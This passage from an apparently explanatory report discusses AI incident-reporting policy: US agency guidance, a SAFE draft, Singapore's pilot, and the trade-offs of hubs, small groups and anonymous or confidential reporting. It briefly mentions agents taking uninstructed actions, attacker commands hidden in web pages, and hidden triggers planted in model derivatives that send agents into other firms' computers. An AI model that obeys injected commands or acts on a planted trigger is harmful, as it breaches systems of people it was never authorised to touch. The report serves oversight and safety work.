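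On 16 October 2026 three US agencies asked organisations that train and test highly capable models to voluntarily share incidents and near misses with two government centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. One centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to the National Security Agency. The guidance is chiefly for companies working on unreleased systems, so it offers little to people who adapt published ones.

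Its definitions also differ from SAFE's. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count only significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. They treat an action as instructed if it results from commands an attacker hid in a web page or from a hidden trigger someone deliberately planted in a model. SAFE's draft makes intent irrelevant. If someone published a derivative with a hidden trigger that sent a member's agent into other companies' computers, the member would apparently have to tell SAFE, but the event would not be a control incident under the US guidance. A centre that added up reports from both sources would be counting different things.

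Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wants countries to settle such differences first. On 28 October, he proposed a pilot at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission that the leaders of Finland and Norway hosted. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, participants would begin by agreeing on common incident categories and what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and consider a wider framework only after seeing what worked. Wong said that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also encounter failures and near misses that no law requires them to report.

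For open-weight models, those users are often the only witnesses, so a scheme that starts with them suits a large number of developers better than one that starts with the developers. The proposal does not settle who would run the exchange, whether companies could report to it directly, or whether all participants would see the same material. A centre could have tiers, in which a small group receives full logs and everyone else receives a warning and a test for the fault. Tiers would reduce the risk of leaks, but they would also give the small group safer products for a while, and smaller developers already suspect the largest ones of wanting that advantage.

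### Hubs, smaller groups and anonymous reports

A central hub solves the problem of finding the right people to tell. Sharing information directly among 1,000 releasers would require almost 500,000 separate relationships, while sharing through a hub would require 1,000. A hub can also detect patterns across reports. If the password fault affected 200 firms and 5% of them reported it, a hub would receive ten reports and have a fair chance of noticing the common cause. If the firms were instead divided at random into 20 separate groups, about 12 groups would receive no report and fewer than two, on average, would receive more than one.

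However, users of a hub cannot tell the 190 firms that said nothing from firms whose agents behaved well. The hub also gathers details of unrepaired faults in one place, which Longpre and colleagues warn would attract attackers.

A company's silence is easier to notice in a smaller group, if the group has the right members. A group for the companies that make or deploy derivatives of one model would receive all ten reports about the password fault. Its larger members would soon know one another, and a company whose agents closely resembled the others' could not easily claim never to have seen the problem. But that resemblance could also make the members direct competitors, and each would then have more to lose by speaking first. These groups would also miss faults that affect several models, such as a flaw in a testing company's exercises, so they would still need a hub to pass lessons between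 them.

Anonymous submission removes most of the reputational risk when any of 200 accounting firms could have written the report, but not when only six frontier developers could have. However, an anonymous reporter gets no credit for being open, and the hub cannot ask it what happened next. The hub also cannot easily tell whether ten reports came from ten firms or from one hostile competitor.

Anonymity also makes it harder to estimate how much firms conceal. Suppose outside researchers independently find 40 of the firms with the password fault, and the hub finds that two of them had already reported it. That suggests a reporting rate of 5%, so the hub's ten reports imply about 200 affected firms. With only two matches the estimate is rough, but it would show that there were more than ten incidents. If the reports carry no names, the hub cannot match them to the researchers' list.

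A confidential system, in which the hub knows the reporters' names but the other members do not, avoids much of this. The hub could give each reporter a dated receipt, which a firm could use to show that it had not hidden the incident if it later became public. SAFE's draft is confidential at first, but the 30-day public account would end the secrecy in many cases, and the affected organisation would know from the first notice whose agent was involved.

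Under all of these arrangements, a small releaser still gains little from its own report. In the earlier example of equal firms that shared one fault, a firm in an industry of 30 gained 2.9 by sharing. If a short form cut the cost of reporting from 10 to 2, each firm would have a reason to report. In an industry of 1,000, the gain is only 0.09, and even the short form costs more than 20 times that. SAFE's series of reports and detailed logs would cost a hobbyist far more than the short form.

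A hub could reward those who report, for example with earlier warnings about faults in the models they use. But everyone else would then keep running faulty models for longer, and most of the people harmed by those models would have had no say in whether anyone filed a report. Once one person has reported a fault, a platform such as Hugging Face can instead put a warning on the page of every derivative it knows about, even if the releaser has never shared anything.
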